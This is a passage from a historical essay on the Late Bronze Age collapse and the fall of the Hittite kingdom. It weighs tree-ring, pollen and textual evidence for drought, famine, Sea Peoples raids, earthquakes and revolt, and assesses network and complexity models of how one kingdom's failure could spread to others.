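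Junipers in dry country grow thin rings when the late spring and summer rains fail, and cereals there need the same rain. Rings also get thinner as a tree ages, so the team removed that trend before comparing years. The six statistical methods they tried gave similar results.

They then had to decide how thin a ring must be to indicate a ruined harvest. A viable wheat crop needs at least roughly 300 mm of rain a year, and the weather station at Polatlı, 17 km from Gordion, recorded less than that in about 20 per cent of years between 1929 and 2009. In 6.25 per cent of years it recorded less than 250 mm, which is generally too little for any cereal. The team therefore treated the thinnest 20 per cent of the ancient rings as bad years and the thinnest 6.25 per cent as probable crop failures.

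Farmers kept stores meant to last through one bad year, but two or three failures in a row were much more dangerous. Between about 1270 and 1135, the rings show only one run of consecutive years at the worst level, from 1198 to 1196. Six to eight of the 12 years from 1198 to 1187 were at least bad years.

The team also measured carbon isotopes in four of the trees. Carbon-13 is heavier than ordinary carbon, and leaves normally take it up less readily. In a drought, a tree closes the pores in its leaves to save water and has to use more of the carbon dioxide already inside them, including the heavier kind, so the new wood contains more carbon-13. The measurements point to dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192, with peaks in 1222–1221 and around 1195.

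No other proposed cause has evidence this precise, but the tree rings are an imperfect record of drought at Hattusa. No junipers grow near Gordion today, so the team could not convert ring widths into millimetres of rain. They could compare juniper rings with rain gauge records in south-western Anatolia, where ring width was related to rainfall, but only loosely. Only six of the ten driest springs between 1931 and 2000 produced rings among the thinnest 13 per cent. Gordion is also some way from Hattusa, although severe droughts in modern times have usually affected most of central Anatolia.

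The timing fits well but not perfectly. De Martino dates the fall of Hatti to between about 1190 and 1180, some years after the worst of the drought, though poor years down to 1187 narrow the gap. A bigger difficulty is that Hatti had survived a drought this severe before. The tree rings show two other three-year droughts at the worst level, in 1494–1492 and 871–869, and the first came in a period when usurpers were fighting over Hatti's throne.

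Manning and colleagues say that they cannot establish direct causation, and that the drought contributed to the collapse but was not its only cause. Cline (2023), in *Tree Rings, Drought, and the Collapse of the Hittite Empire*, goes a little further, saying drought was probably "the principal driving force" behind many of the period's troubles. He points out that after several bad years people may have had to eat the seed they needed for the next crop.

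Drought would also help explain why Hatti fell and Egypt did not. Egyptian harvests depended on the Nile flood, which was fairly reliable, and boats could carry the grain. Hattusa was far from the sea, and carrying bulk grain overland was impractical. The Hittite state also relied on cereals for much of its tax income, so a failed harvest left it unable to feed its soldiers while its people went hungry.

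### The longer dry period

Pollen records cover more of the region than the Gordion trees, but their dates are much less exact. For *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (2013), Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues counted the pollen in 84 samples from a mud core taken from a salt lake near Larnaca, on Cyprus. They grouped most of the plants as either dry steppe or Mediterranean woodland. Steppe plants were most dominant between about 1200 and 850 BCE, and farming around the lake declined sharply from about 1200. A core from Gibala, on the Syrian coast, showed a similar dry period. The team concluded that drought had caused famine, which set the Sea Peoples moving.

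Knapp and Manning object that the dates are too imprecise to support this. The Cyprus core has only three radiocarbon dates, at about 1590 BCE, 1420 BCE and 1220 CE. The whole dry period falls between the second and third, which are more than 2,600 years apart, so its date is an estimate based on the depth of the mud. At Gibala, the sample that marks the end of the last wet phase could date from anywhere between about 1310 and 1106 BCE.

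A third core, from the Sea of Galilee, has the same problem. Archaeology Magazine's *More Evidence For Crippling Bronze Age Drought* (2013) reported that oaks and pines there declined sharply between 1250 and 1100. When Knapp and Manning reanalysed the radiocarbon dates, they found that the layers showing this decline could belong anywhere between 1665 and 765. They also went through a review of 94 dated climate records from the region, and none that covered the end of the Bronze Age was consistently accurate to within ten years. With dates this imprecise, a researcher could easily match a drought to a collapse that happened a century earlier.

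Manning co-wrote this critique seven years before the tree-ring study. The Gordion rings largely resolve it for central Anatolia, but not for Cyprus, Syria or Greece. Still, cave deposits, lake levels and sea sediments mostly indicate that the eastern Mediterranean became drier in the last centuries of the second millennium, and Knapp and Manning accept this. Joël Guiot, one of Kaniewski's co-authors, conceded in Earth Magazine's *Environmental changes contributed to Mediterranean cultural crisis* that climate was not the only cause of the collapse.

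In a July 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, Katherine Power and Qiong Zhang of Stockholm University offered a possible explanation for the drying. They used the climate model EC-Earth to simulate the past 8,000 years. According to the German broadcaster DW, the model divides the planet into cells about 125 km across and calculates conditions in each cell for every month.

According to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations*, the eastern Mediterranean dried gradually over thousands of years because of slow changes in Earth's orbit. Monsoons weakened and winds shifted, so less moisture arrived from Africa. Shorter fluctuations in the Atlantic Ocean and the atmosphere added to this trend or offset it. The worst droughts came when several of these natural cycles coincided and reinforced one another. Power says this pushed the region past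 "a critical hydroclimatic threshold".

The simulation may help explain how such severe droughts could occur without any single extraordinary event. It is less useful for dating them, because a climate model generates its own year-to-year weather. Its grid is also coarse, with Gordion and Hattusa only about two cells apart. The tree rings are much better evidence for the harvests of the 1190s.

A long drought could have hindered recovery even if it did not start the collapse. *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present* (2025), a review of research on climate and violence, says climate change complicated recovery after 1200. Kaniewski's team notes that states reappeared on Cyprus in the eighth century, after the drought had ended. This might help explain why nobody soon rebuilt a large kingdom in Anatolia, though it can't explain why the old one fell.

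War may have made the effects of the drought worse. *Fluctuations of viti- and oleiculture traditions in the Bronze and Iron Age* (2025) used carbon isotopes in ancient plant remains to study farming in the Levant. Late Bronze Age vines and olives there were short of water, even though many of the sites were in areas with more than 400 mm of rain a year. The study suggests that the sieges, revolts and wars involving Egypt, Hatti and the Syrian kingdoms may have disrupted farming. This is only a possible reading of the results, and the main wars between Egypt and Hatti ended long before 1200.

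### Famine and the grain ships

Nine texts mention famine, grain shortages or grain shipments in this period, by Knapp and Manning's count. These are the main ones.

| Text | What it reports | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Puduhepa of Hatti to Ramesses II | She has no grain, and asks him to take over the horses, cattle and sheep of a dowry | Mid-13th century |
| A letter that may be the reply | A Hittite delegation goes to Egypt for barley and wheat | After the peace of 1259 |
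| Merneptah's own account | He sent grain "to keep alive the land of Hatti" | Late 13th century |
| Merneptah to Ugarit | Egypt is sending grain to relieve a famine there | Late 13th century |
| The governor of Ugarit to an Egyptian official in Canaan | A grain shipment from Canaan to Ugarit | 13th century |
| The king of Hatti to the king of Ugarit | Ugarit has failed to provide a ship and crew to carry 2,000 measures of grain from northern Syria to Ura, in southern Anatolia | 13th century |
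| Probably the king of Hatti to the king of Ugarit | Quotes Ugarit's king as saying that he has no grain left | Uncertain |
| Unknown sender, perhaps at Emar | There is famine, and everyone is about to starve | Uncertain |

The texts show that Hatti sometimes needed foreign grain, but none can be tied to the drought of 1198–1196. Puduhepa wrote roughly half a century earlier, while negotiating over a dowry, when pleading poverty could be useful. Merneptah became pharaoh in 1213 and reigned for about ten years, so his grain reached Hatti before the three worst years. Its timing does fit the longer dry spell that Manning's team found in the isotopes.

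Some scholars doubt that these texts reflect much of a crisis. Divon thinks many of them may not concern food shortages at all. Broodbank reads the shipments as a sign of strength, since they are the first recorded bulk shipments of grain over long distances by sea. But a kingdom could be short of food and still strong enough to import it. Merneptah's phrase about keeping Hatti alive may be a boast, but it would be an odd way to describe ordinary trade.

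The grain shipments count against the idea that the Great Kings ruined one another. Egypt had been Hatti's main enemy two generations before, and famine in Hatti gave it a chance to take back Amurru. Under the peace of 1259, however, Merneptah sent food, perhaps out of brotherhood or to keep Hatti as a buffer against Assyria.

Manning and colleagues suggest that Ugarit and other ports later withheld grain from Hatti. The complaint about the missing ship partly supports this, and the Hittite king called the shipment "a matter of life or death". But Ugarit's king said he had no grain, and he may have been telling the truth. Even if he was lying, he was a vassal failing his overlord, and no surviving text shows one Great King trying to starve another.

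### The Sea Peoples

"Sea Peoples" is a modern name for several groups that Egyptian scribes listed separately. Ramesses III described his victory over them on the walls of his temple at Medinet Habu, where he named the Peleset, Tjeker, Shekelesh, Denyen and Weshesh.

Some of the groups that scholars include under this name were known long before 1200. The Lukka and the Sherden appear in the Amarna letters, in the fourteenth century, and again in Egyptian records from Merneptah's fifth year, along with the Shekelesh and others. The Great Kings had therefore coexisted with such groups for more than a century. If these groups helped to bring down kingdoms around 1200, either they had become more dangerous or the kingdoms had become weaker.

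The temple at Medinet Habu is poor evidence for a great invasion. Its scribes and sculptors worked to glorify the pharaoh, and several of the lands he said had been overrun were not. Liverani and other scholars think the Egyptians condensed many small fights, spread over several generations, into a couple of imaginary battles. Roberts, who has studied how the temple's reliefs depict foreigners, doubts that the reliefs can establish an invasion of the usual kind.

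The letters from Ugarit are more believable, partly because the numbers in them are small. In one, a king complains of losing towns to seven ships. Excavators thought this tablet was still in a kiln when the city fell, so scholars dated it to Ugarit's last days. According to Knapp and Manning, the "kiln" was really an oven that squatters built in the ruins, and the tablet had probably fallen from an upper floor in a basket. So the raid could have happened years before the city was destroyed.

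Raiders from the sea are a good explanation for the burning of Ugarit but not of Hattusa, which was far inland and which the court had emptied before the fires. Archaeologists usually identify the Peleset with the Philistines, who settled on the coast of Canaan. Yasur-Landau found little sign of conquest there, which casts doubt on the idea that these were the people who destroyed Hatti. At Ashkelon the newcomers moved onto a deserted site, and at Ashdod there is no clear evidence of a violent takeover.

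Knapp and Manning conclude that the Sea Peoples were "merely a symptom, not the cause" of the collapse. Hitchcock and Maeir describe them as pirates whose ranks included refugees, mutineers and masterless warriors, the kind of men that failing kingdoms produce. But even if the raiders were a symptom, their attacks could still do further damage. The people of Ugarit had survived food shortages before somebody burned the city.

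Kaniewski's team argues that drought drove the raiders. Knapp and Manning reply that Cyprus and parts of the Levant are among the driest places in the Mediterranean, which makes them a strange destination for people fleeing drought. One possible answer is that hungry people go where others have stored food, and Egypt had more grain than anyone, but no text records the raiders' own reasons.

Hatti's wars made the raids worse by drawing Ugarit's troops and ships away from its coast. But as far as we know, Hatti's king, Suppiluliuma II, was not fighting another Great King. He claimed victories over several peoples in Anatolia, including the Lukka, and over Alashiya (Cyprus), none of whom were on his father's list of equals. He says he met Alashiya's ships three times at sea and burned them.

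The treaty that barred ships of Ahhiyawa from reaching Assyria may show a more direct link to rivalry. If Bryce is right that the ships carried fighters looking for work, the Great Kings' wars had helped create a market for armed men with ships. Those men would have needed another way to make a living when the hiring stopped. This is a guess based on a disputed reading of a damaged line.

### Earthquakes and disease

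A big earthquake can put more strain on the next stretch of a fault, which may then break days or years later. In 2000 the geophysicist Amos Nur and Eric Cline proposed that such a series, an "earthquake storm", struck the region between about 1225 and 1175 BC. The sites they thought it might have damaged included Mycenae, Tiryns, Midea and Thebes in Greece, Troy in Anatolia, and Ugarit, Megiddo and Acco in the Levant. They did not claim that earthquakes alone could have ended whole societies.

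Even the more limited claim is hard to prove. All these places are prone to earthquakes, but an enemy, a flood or poor construction may also bring down a wall. Millek attributes the destruction of Midea to warfare, while the archaeologist Joseph Maran thinks an earthquake probably struck the site. The team that studied the Sea of Galilee pollen rejected the idea of an earthquake storm, pointing out that no text mentions major earthquakes, that studies of ancient faults do not support such a storm, and that cities in the Levant continued to burn until about 1100.

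Earthquakes may well have damaged some Greek palaces, but they don't explain why nobody restored palace government afterwards. People on Crete, for instance, have usually recovered from earthquakes without lasting change. They also don't explain why the Hittite court packed up and left. Earthquakes are the only proposed cause with no conceivable connection to great-power rivalry.

The evidence for an epidemic around 1200 is weaker still. Dickinson lists disease among the possible strains on the Greek palaces but finds no evidence of it, while Cline calls it quite possible. Famine makes outbreaks more likely, so disease could have followed the drought in Anatolia without being recorded in the few surviving texts.

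The best-documented plague of the period came more than a century before the collapse. Mursili II said in his prayers that prisoners from his father's war against Egypt had brought the disease to Hatti, where it killed people for years. If he was right, rivalry between Great Kings helped cause a plague that seriously harmed the side that was winning. But Hatti recovered and fought Egypt again at Qadesh.

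### Revolt from within

Maran has made the fullest argument for internal revolt, using the kingdoms around Tiryns and Mycenae. After destruction in the middle of the thirteenth century, their rulers began large building programmes, partly for defence and partly to display their power. Villagers had to supply the labour and food, as well as soldiers. Maran thinks the strain led to rebellion. On this account, the destruction of the villages was probably the decisive loss, because the palaces could not last long without what they took from the countryside.

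Knapp and Manning find this persuasive, and it would help explain how a drought could bring down a government. A palace that already took most of what its villages could spare would have had nothing left to demand in a bad year. But they admit that the crucial evidence, from excavated villages, is missing. Dickinson doubts that the burden was so heavy, and notes that workers had finished some of these projects up to half a century before the palaces fell.

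In Hatti the most likely rebels were members of the royal family. The descendants of the usurper Hattusili III at Hattusa shared power with related kings at Carchemish and at Tarhuntassa, in the south. Some scholars read a group of controversial late inscriptions as evidence of a long struggle for the throne between Hattusa and Kurunta, the king of Tarhuntassa. Such a struggle could have given the court a reason to leave its capital even with no enemy nearby, since a king who had lost the support of his southern relatives might no longer have been able to feed or defend the city.

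Other Great Kings sometimes took sides in these quarrels, as Assyria and Egypt had done over Hattusili. But the Hittite throne had been changing hands by murder and usurpation long before Assyria was a great power. Rivalry among the Great Kings therefore did not create these quarrels, though it meant a usurper could gain from foreign support.

### A test across many crises

Cline describes the collapse as a "perfect storm" in which drought, famine, invasion, earthquakes and revolt came in quick succession. This explanation is hard to test, because if five things went wrong at about the same time, nobody can tell from one case which of them mattered.

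Comparing many crises is one way round this. The political scientist William Thompson tried it for Mesopotamia, whose states repeatedly grew, centralised and broke up. His study covered 3400 to 1000 BCE, according to a review in Russian (Popov 2006). *Premodern Historical Systems* (Chase-Dunn 2004), which introduced the journal issue containing the study, lists its main variables as urbanisation, economic disorder, trade disruptions, climate change and incursions by peoples from the edges of the region.

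Thompson used logit analysis, which estimates how the odds of an event, such as a political crisis, change when a given condition is present. He first compared the variables in pairs, then together, to see which links remained after accounting for the other variables.

In the final test in *Complexity, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Serial Mesopotamian Fragmentation*, which used 11 variables, Thompson (2004) found that deteriorating climate was linked to political and economic crises, the break-up of states and falling population. He also tested the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and public works, and that each addition brings less benefit than the one before. Thompson found that these diminishing returns were closely linked to the break-up of states, but that both the diminishing returns and the break-ups were less closely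 linked to recurring crises than he had expected.

This is useful support for the role of climate, because it doesn't depend on what happened around 1200. It applies less directly to Hatti, because farmers in central Anatolia depended on rain, while those in southern Mesopotamia irrigated with river water. Thompson also had to date ancient climate changes using the records available in 2004, which were no more precise than those Knapp and Manning later criticised. Chase-Dunn's list does not include war between great powers, so the test can't measure how much their rivalry mattered.

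### Did the Great Kings ruin one another?

The timing of Hatti's fall suggests that rivalry with the other great powers did not destroy it. Hatti survived Ramesses' repeated campaigns in Syria after Qadesh, and its defeat by Assyria at Nihriya. By the time Hattusa emptied, Egypt and Hatti had been at peace for about 70 years, Tukulti-Ninurta I of Assyria was dead, and Assyria had lost Babylonia. No two Great Kings are known to have been at war then.

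The Great Kings had weakened themselves in less direct ways. Hatti lost soldiers and prestige at Nihriya. Competing for Syria had left it with a long coast to defend and vassals who were loyal mainly while it was strong. A kingdom with more troops and grain to spare might have survived the 1190s. But even without a rival, Hatti would have faced the drought and the disputed succession, and it would have had no pharaoh to send it food.

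Babylon's Kassite dynasty fell to its neighbours, but in a conquest that brought Elam plunder and prisoners rather than a war of mutual ruin. The most likely causes of Hatti's fall were drought and trouble at home, and the other Great Kings had little part in either. The result was still much like that of a war of mutual ruin, with one Great King gone, others weakened and nobody in control.

This conclusion depends partly on the absence of records. Few tablets survive from the reign of Suppiluliuma II, so a last war with Assyria could be missing from the Hittite records. But an Assyrian king who had driven the Hittites out of Hattusa would surely have boasted about it, and no such boast has turned up.

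## How one kingdom's failure could bring down others

When one great kingdom fell, the others lost the goods it had sent them, the troops it had promised and the buffer its lands had provided. Hatti's fall could therefore have damaged the other kingdoms even though they had little part in causing it. How badly it hurt them depends on what they needed from one another and whether they could get it elsewhere.

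### Copper, tin and a shipwreck

Bronze is about nine parts copper to one part tin, and armies and workshops needed it constantly. Much of the region's copper came from Cyprus. Tin is far rarer, and apart from some small deposits in Anatolia, it had to come from far away.

In 1982 a sponge diver found a wreck off Uluburun, a cape in southern Turkey. The ship sank in the late fourteenth century BCE. Its cargo is the best evidence for how these metals travelled. *The Uluburun Shipwreck and Late Bronze Age Trade* (Pulak 2008) describes about 10 tons of copper, mostly in 354 slabs averaging 24 kg each. Lead isotopes suggest the copper came from Cyprus. Divers also recovered nearly a ton of tin, but the ship must have carried more, because some of the tin had turned to paste and fell apart as they dug. The copper and tin on board would have made about 11 tons of bronze.

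The rest of the cargo came from all over the region and beyond. It included half a ton of resin, probably from around the Sea of Galilee, as well as blue glass, ebony from tropical Africa, hippopotamus teeth and ostrich eggshells. Pulak thinks the ship was heading for the Aegean, probably the Greek mainland.

Most of the copper ingots were whole, while most of the tin was in pieces that had been cut from larger ingots before loading. Pulak (2009), in *The Uluburun Tin Ingots and the Shipment of Tin by Sea*, infers from this that the copper came fairly directly from Cyprus to a port on the Levantine coast, while the tin had passed through several hands and perhaps sat in storage.

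Researchers disagree about where the Late Bronze Age kingdoms got their tin. In *Tin from Uluburun shipwreck shows small-scale commodity exchange fueled continental tin supply*, Powell, Frachetti and colleagues (2022) traced a third of the wreck's tin to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan and the rest to the Taurus mountains in Anatolia. In *Why Central Asia's Mushiston is not a source*, Berger, Kaniuth and colleagues (2023) rejected the proposed Tajik mine, Mushiston, as a source. When they smelted its ore, the tin contained thousands of times more iron, copper and arsenic than the Uluburun ingots. They think some of the tin came from south-west England and some perhaps from Afghanistan. Trace elements and isotopes in tin from three wrecks off Israel also match ores from Cornwall and Devon.

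If most tin came overland from Central Asia, a war in Mesopotamia could have cut off everyone to the west. If much of it came from Britain through France and Sardinia, the Great Kings controlled little of the route, and the fall of Hatti would have disrupted the supply less. Cyprus may have mattered more to the trade than any of the great kingdoms. Some of the tin ingots found off Israel bear signs in the Cypriot script, and *Isotope systematics and chemical composition of tin ingots from Mochlos (Crete)* cites Kassianidou's argument that the island dominated the trade in both copper and tin.

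Losing the tin supply would probably have hurt only gradually, because smiths can melt down old bronze. Another ship, which sank at Cape Gelidonya around 1200, carried mostly scrap, including broken tools and weapons. Tin also kept reaching the region after the disasters. Kingdoms needed grain more urgently, because it could not be reused as bronze could, but only a few texts record grain shipments.

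### A model of ten states

*Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the loss of such ties could have spread the collapse. Most of its evidence comes from *1177 B.C.*, a book by Cline, who also co-wrote the paper. The book documents or implies at least 175 exchanges among 28 polities, including marriages, wars, military aid, trade and disease.

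The team reduced these to a network of ten places: Assyria, Babylonia, Canaan, Crete, Cyprus, Egypt, mainland Greece, Hatti, western Anatolia and Ugarit. Two places could have a political tie (friendly relations or a defence pact), a commercial tie (trade), or both. The team graded each tie from 1 to 4 and kept only those graded 3 or 4, which left 21 political and 27 commercial ties out of a possible 45 of each.

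They then removed one or more places and checked whether the others could survive. A place had to meet two conditions:

- It had political ties to at least two places that were still standing.
- It kept at least a third of its original commercial ties.

A place that failed either test dropped out of both networks, which could make others fail in turn. The team repeated the check until nothing more fell. They measured the damage as

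D = Nr / (N − Ni)

where N is the number of places at the start, Ni is the number the team removed and Nr is the number that fell as a result. If they removed one place out of ten and one more fell, D was 1/9, or 11 per cent.

| What they removed | Number of cases | What fell as a result | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 8 of 10 | Nothing | 0 |
| One place | 2 of 10 | One of the other nine | 11% |
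| Two places | 27 of 45 | Nothing | 0 |
| Two places | 15 of 45 | One or two of the other eight | 12.5% or 25% |
| Egypt and Ugarit | 1 of 45 | Five of the other eight | 62.5% |
| Hatti and Egypt | 1 of 45 | All eight | 100% |
| Hatti and Ugarit | 1 of 45 | All eight | 100% |

Hatti was one of two places whose loss brought down another. The paper gives mainland Greece as the other, but also lists Greece among the harmless losses, so one of these statements must be a mistake. The team then removed every possible set of three and four places. These removals did more damage, and most of the worst included one of the three dangerous pairs.

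Linkov and colleagues prefer the run with Hatti and Ugarit, which both fell at about the same time, to the run with Hatti and Egypt, because Egypt did not collapse. In the preferred run, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan lose too many political ties and fall first. Greece and Crete then lose too much trade and fall too. Egypt is left with two of its eight commercial ties and falls next, followed by Assyria and Babylonia.

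### Five states on paper

A smaller example, with invented ties and only the political rule, shows why two losses can have a much larger effect than one. Suppose there are five states, Hatti, Egypt, Ugarit, Cyprus and Assyria, and every pair has a tie except Cyprus and Assyria. Hatti, Egypt and Ugarit then have four ties each, and Cyprus and Assyria have three.

If Hatti falls, Cyprus and Assyria each still have two ties, to Egypt and Ugarit, which is just enough to survive. Egypt and Ugarit have three ties each. No other kingdom falls, and the same is true if any other single kingdom falls instead.

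If Hatti and Ugarit both fail, Cyprus and Assyria are each left with only a tie to Egypt, so they fail too. Egypt's only remaining ties were to those two states, so it also fails. All three states that survived the initial loss have now failed, and D is 3/(5 − 2), or 100 per cent. Losing Hatti and Egypt, or Egypt and Ugarit, has the same effect. Losing any of the other seven pairs causes no further failures, because the three states left all have ties to one another.

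A single extra tie would change this. If Cyprus and Assyria were friends, any three survivors would support one another and no pair of losses would spread. Changing the rule also changes the result:

| Ties a state needs to survive | Single losses that spread | Double losses that spread |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Two | 0 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Three | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

The same system of five states and nine ties can look almost indestructible or very fragile, depending on how many ties a state needs to survive. No Bronze Age text records that number.

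### How much the model proves

Linkov and colleagues chose their threshold by trying different values. When a place needed only one political tie, they found the network "too robust". When it needed three, the network collapsed before they had removed anything. They settled on two because only that value gave interesting results. This is reasonable for studying how a cascade might work, but it means we can't use the model to judge whether the real kingdoms were so fragile.

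Even the result for three ties is puzzling. Under that rule, a place has at most two political ties left when it fails, so five failures would remove at most ten of the 21. At least 11 would remain, but the five surviving places could have only ten ties among them. The loss of political ties alone must therefore leave at least six places standing. Either the loss of trade brought down the others, or the network did not collapse completely.

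Dropping the weaker ties also affected the result. The original network had 89 of 90 possible one-way trade links, so almost every place traded with every other. A place with nine partners would have had to lose seven of them to fail the trade test. The team removed the weak links partly to make the network sparse enough to test. But a weak link can grow in a crisis, for example when a king who rarely bought grain from a neighbour suddenly needs a shipload.

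The trade threshold is a safer assumption, because Linkov and colleagues got similar results whether they required a place to keep a third, a half or two thirds of its original ties. They also considered a better rule, under which a place would fail if it lost its only source of something essential, but they lacked enough data on who supplied what. The model therefore counts trading partners but ignores what they sell. Removing Cyprus alone causes no other place in the model to fail, even if it supplied everyone's copper.

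A more serious problem is that the authors' preferred run destroys Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, all of which survived in reality. They rejected another run because it destroyed Egypt. If Egypt's survival rules out that run, it should also count against the preferred one. They reply, in effect, that these three kingdoms were the last to fall in the model and the least damaged in history, and they take this as some confirmation.

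The order in which the kingdoms fall is somewhat informative, but the rules produce part of it automatically. Once Egypt has fallen, Assyria and Babylonia can have ties only with each other. The rules require two political ties, so both must fall whatever their real condition. The fraction rule also puts Egypt at a disadvantage for having traded widely. Because it has eight trading partners, it needs at least three to survive, so the model cannot end with only Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia left.

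The falls of Hatti and Ugarit were also connected. Hatti had called away the troops and ships of Ugarit, its vassal, before the raiders came. In the model, though, Ugarit survives the loss of Hatti. Removing Hatti alone brings down only one other place, which can't be Ugarit because losing both would have brought down all the others. The model cannot represent an overlord stripping its vassal's defences.

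The model also leaves out anything a kingdom could gain from another's fall. Assyria became a great power when Mitanni collapsed, and the Phoenician ports prospered after Ugarit was gone. The model doesn't allow for new partners or recovery. Its ties have no dates, although much of the pottery trade had declined well before 1200. Places with large archives may look better connected than they were, and Ugarit's archive is one of the richest.

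Drought may still have mattered by making kingdoms more likely to fail at the same time. A network that could absorb one failure might not absorb two at once. Suppose Hatti and Ugarit each had a one in 20 chance of failing in a given decade, for unrelated reasons. The chance of both failing would be one in 400. If drought doubled each risk, the chance of both failing would rise to one in 100. A drought that struck both kingdoms together would raise it further.

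### When solving problems stops paying

Tainter's theory of diminishing returns, which Thompson tested on Mesopotamia, describes how a single society weakens from within. Each new layer of officials and rules achieves less for the resources it uses, so the society has less left to meet the next shock.

The rising cost of running Hatti could help explain why it failed in a drought when it had survived an earlier one just as bad. Rivalry may have contributed, because a king could not safely cut his army while his neighbours kept theirs. But the long peace with Egypt should have made savings easier, and no known accounts show whether Hatti's costs were rising.

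Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned the theory into a simulation of 400 workers with random links between them. Each worker produces one unit of energy in a perfect year, and bad years reduce everyone's output. Whenever output per head falls below the society's needs, one worker becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing, but the workers linked to them become more productive as a group. The total is

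E = R(L + C^φ)

where R is how good the year is, L is the number of ordinary workers and C is the number with links to an administrator. In one set of runs φ was 1.05.

In a perfect year, 400 workers with no administrators produce 400 units. If 20 of them become administrators linked to all the other 380, those 380 produce about 511. With 100 administrators, output falls back to about 400, and with 200 it falls to 261. Even then, the society answers every shortage by appointing another administrator, so eventually it has no workers and produces nothing.

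Schunck and colleagues found that the society usually lasted much longer if agents changed roles at random often enough, with at least one switch per step on average. In one such run, it settled with slightly more than half its members as administrators. It counted as surviving only because some members were still working, and it produced about half the energy it supposedly needed.

The simulation shows that Tainter's mechanism is coherent, but not that Bronze Age kingdoms worked this way, because the rules allow no deliberate cuts. Schunck and colleagues defend this by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely simplify themselves on purpose. But the Hittite court could leave its capital, and Egypt could give up distant garrisons and was still a kingdom afterwards.

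Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, put more weight on natural resources. In their model, resources feed an economy, the economy feeds a bureaucracy, and all three produce pollution. Each flow depends on the size of the stocks it connects. The economy grows, uses up its resources and then shrinks, often faster than it grew. Cutting the bureaucracy then does not restore prosperity, because the resources are gone.

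In the model's main runs, resources never renew, so decline is certain from the start. That assumption may be reasonable for a silver mine, but it fits Anatolian wheat poorly because harvests can recover when the rain returns. The model therefore supports a theory of depletion more than it supports Tainter's idea about administration.

Bardi and colleagues prefer a single general cause to a list of separate misfortunes, and contrast Tainter with Cline on this point. Tainter mocked an earlier historian's account of the fall of Rome as "just bad luck". A theory that covers many collapses is easier to test than one made for a single case. But a general weakness can't explain why Hatti fell around 1190 and Assyria did not, unless someone can show that the weakness was more advanced in Hatti.

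In *Navigating the precipice*, Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues (2025) try to combine these ideas with the network of ten places, without doing any new runs. They borrow the idea of carrying capacity, roughly how much demand the environment can support, from the economist Kenneth Arrow. In their account, trade let cities grow beyond what local harvests could feed. Drought then lowered the carrying capacity while palaces and armies became more expensive, and the ties between kingdoms spread each one's troubles to the others.

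This is a sensible way to connect the theories, since Tainter explains why a kingdom might be weak and the network explains how its failure might spread. But Galaitsi and colleagues don't estimate any kingdom's population, grain supply or administrative costs. Some of their examples also fit badly. They count the burning of Hazor and Lachish as part of a collapse that began in the early twelfth century, but by Millek's dates Hazor burned decades before the collapse began and Lachish decades after.

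### Three ways for a system to fail

Systemic risk is the danger that one or more disruptions will spread until a whole system fails. In contagion, trouble passes from one member to the next, as in a banking panic. A system may also depend on a few hubs, so that losing one disables the rest, much as a failed transmitter can black out a region. In what specialists call synchronous failure, several strains build up separately, then strike together and make one another worse.

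Kemp and Cline think synchronous failure best fits the Bronze Age collapse. Inequality and dependence on trade built up over generations, and then drought, raids and perhaps earthquakes struck within decades. They describe three ways the damage could cause more damage. Food shortages led to fighting, which further disrupted the food supply. Ruined cities produced refugees and unemployed soldiers, some of whom became pirates and attacked other cities. Lost trade and harvests reduced the kings' revenue, leaving them less able to stop the fighting or the piracy.

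On this view, each disaster made the next more likely, so the phrase "perfect storm" is misleading if it suggests that unrelated disasters happened to coincide. The letters from Ugarit offer some support, since they show hunger, raids and absent troops in the same kingdom within a short time. The other links are less certain, because the raiders' motives are unknown and there is little evidence of growing inequality.

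In 2022 Kemp and Cline also wrote that nobody could tell whether losing one important hub city had destabilised the network, because the dates were too poor to put the failures in order. Two years later Cline helped build the model in which losing Hatti and Ugarit destabilises the network, but the dates were still not good enough to test it.

A good test would compare places with similar harvests but different trade and diplomatic ties, or the reverse. If failure spread mainly through those ties, the closest partners of Hatti and Ugarit should have suffered most. If drought was the main cause, dry places should have suffered whether or not their partners fell. Carchemish is hard to explain by contagion because it outlived both Hatti and Ugarit despite its close ties to them.

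### Why some kingdoms recovered

Carchemish may have survived because the Hittite empire was modular, meaning that one part could fail without stopping the others. The king of Carchemish belonged to the Hittite royal family, but he had his own city, officials and troops, so he could keep ruling when orders stopped coming from Hattusa. Ugarit also had its own king and officials, but its army was away and the city fell, so a separate government was not enough by itself.

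Egypt benefited from the Nile's harvests and from its people's continued belief in the office of pharaoh, even when rivals fought over it. Egyptian officials in Canaan also seem to have responded to the drought by growing more grain and breeding hardier cattle, though they could not have known how long it would last.

The ports of the Lebanese coast took over trade that Ugarit had handled. Recovery took longest in Greece. Farmers could go on farming, but clerks who had kept accounts for a palace had no employer.

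Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they are harder to test because scholars chose a separate reason for each survivor after they knew the outcome. They treat Egypt's strong central monarchy as a strength, but the strong central palaces of Greece as a weakness. For a convincing theory, they would need to specify in advance which kind of centralisation helps.

It is also unclear whether the old ties helped anyone rebuild. Trade continued in smaller networks, but Assyria did not rely on it for long. It held out for about a century, then lost much of its territory to drought and Aramaean attacks. When it expanded again in the ninth century, it rebuilt by seizing from its neighbours much of what its earlier kings had obtained through gifts and trade.

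## Whether collapse replaced hegemony or delayed it

By the middle of the ninth century BCE, more than three hundred years after Hatti fell, Assyria dominated the region. It collected tribute from Lake Van to the Mediterranean, and none of its neighbours could match it. The collapse may have prevented a single power from ruling the surviving kingdoms, or only delayed it. Wilkinson's snapshots are the best available check because they continue for five centuries after 1200 BCE.

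### Eighty-one snapshots

For each decade, Wilkinson summarised the published histories of the region and then gave the decade's last year one of his seven labels. Each label describes only that year, so a power could rise and fall between two labelled years without showing up.

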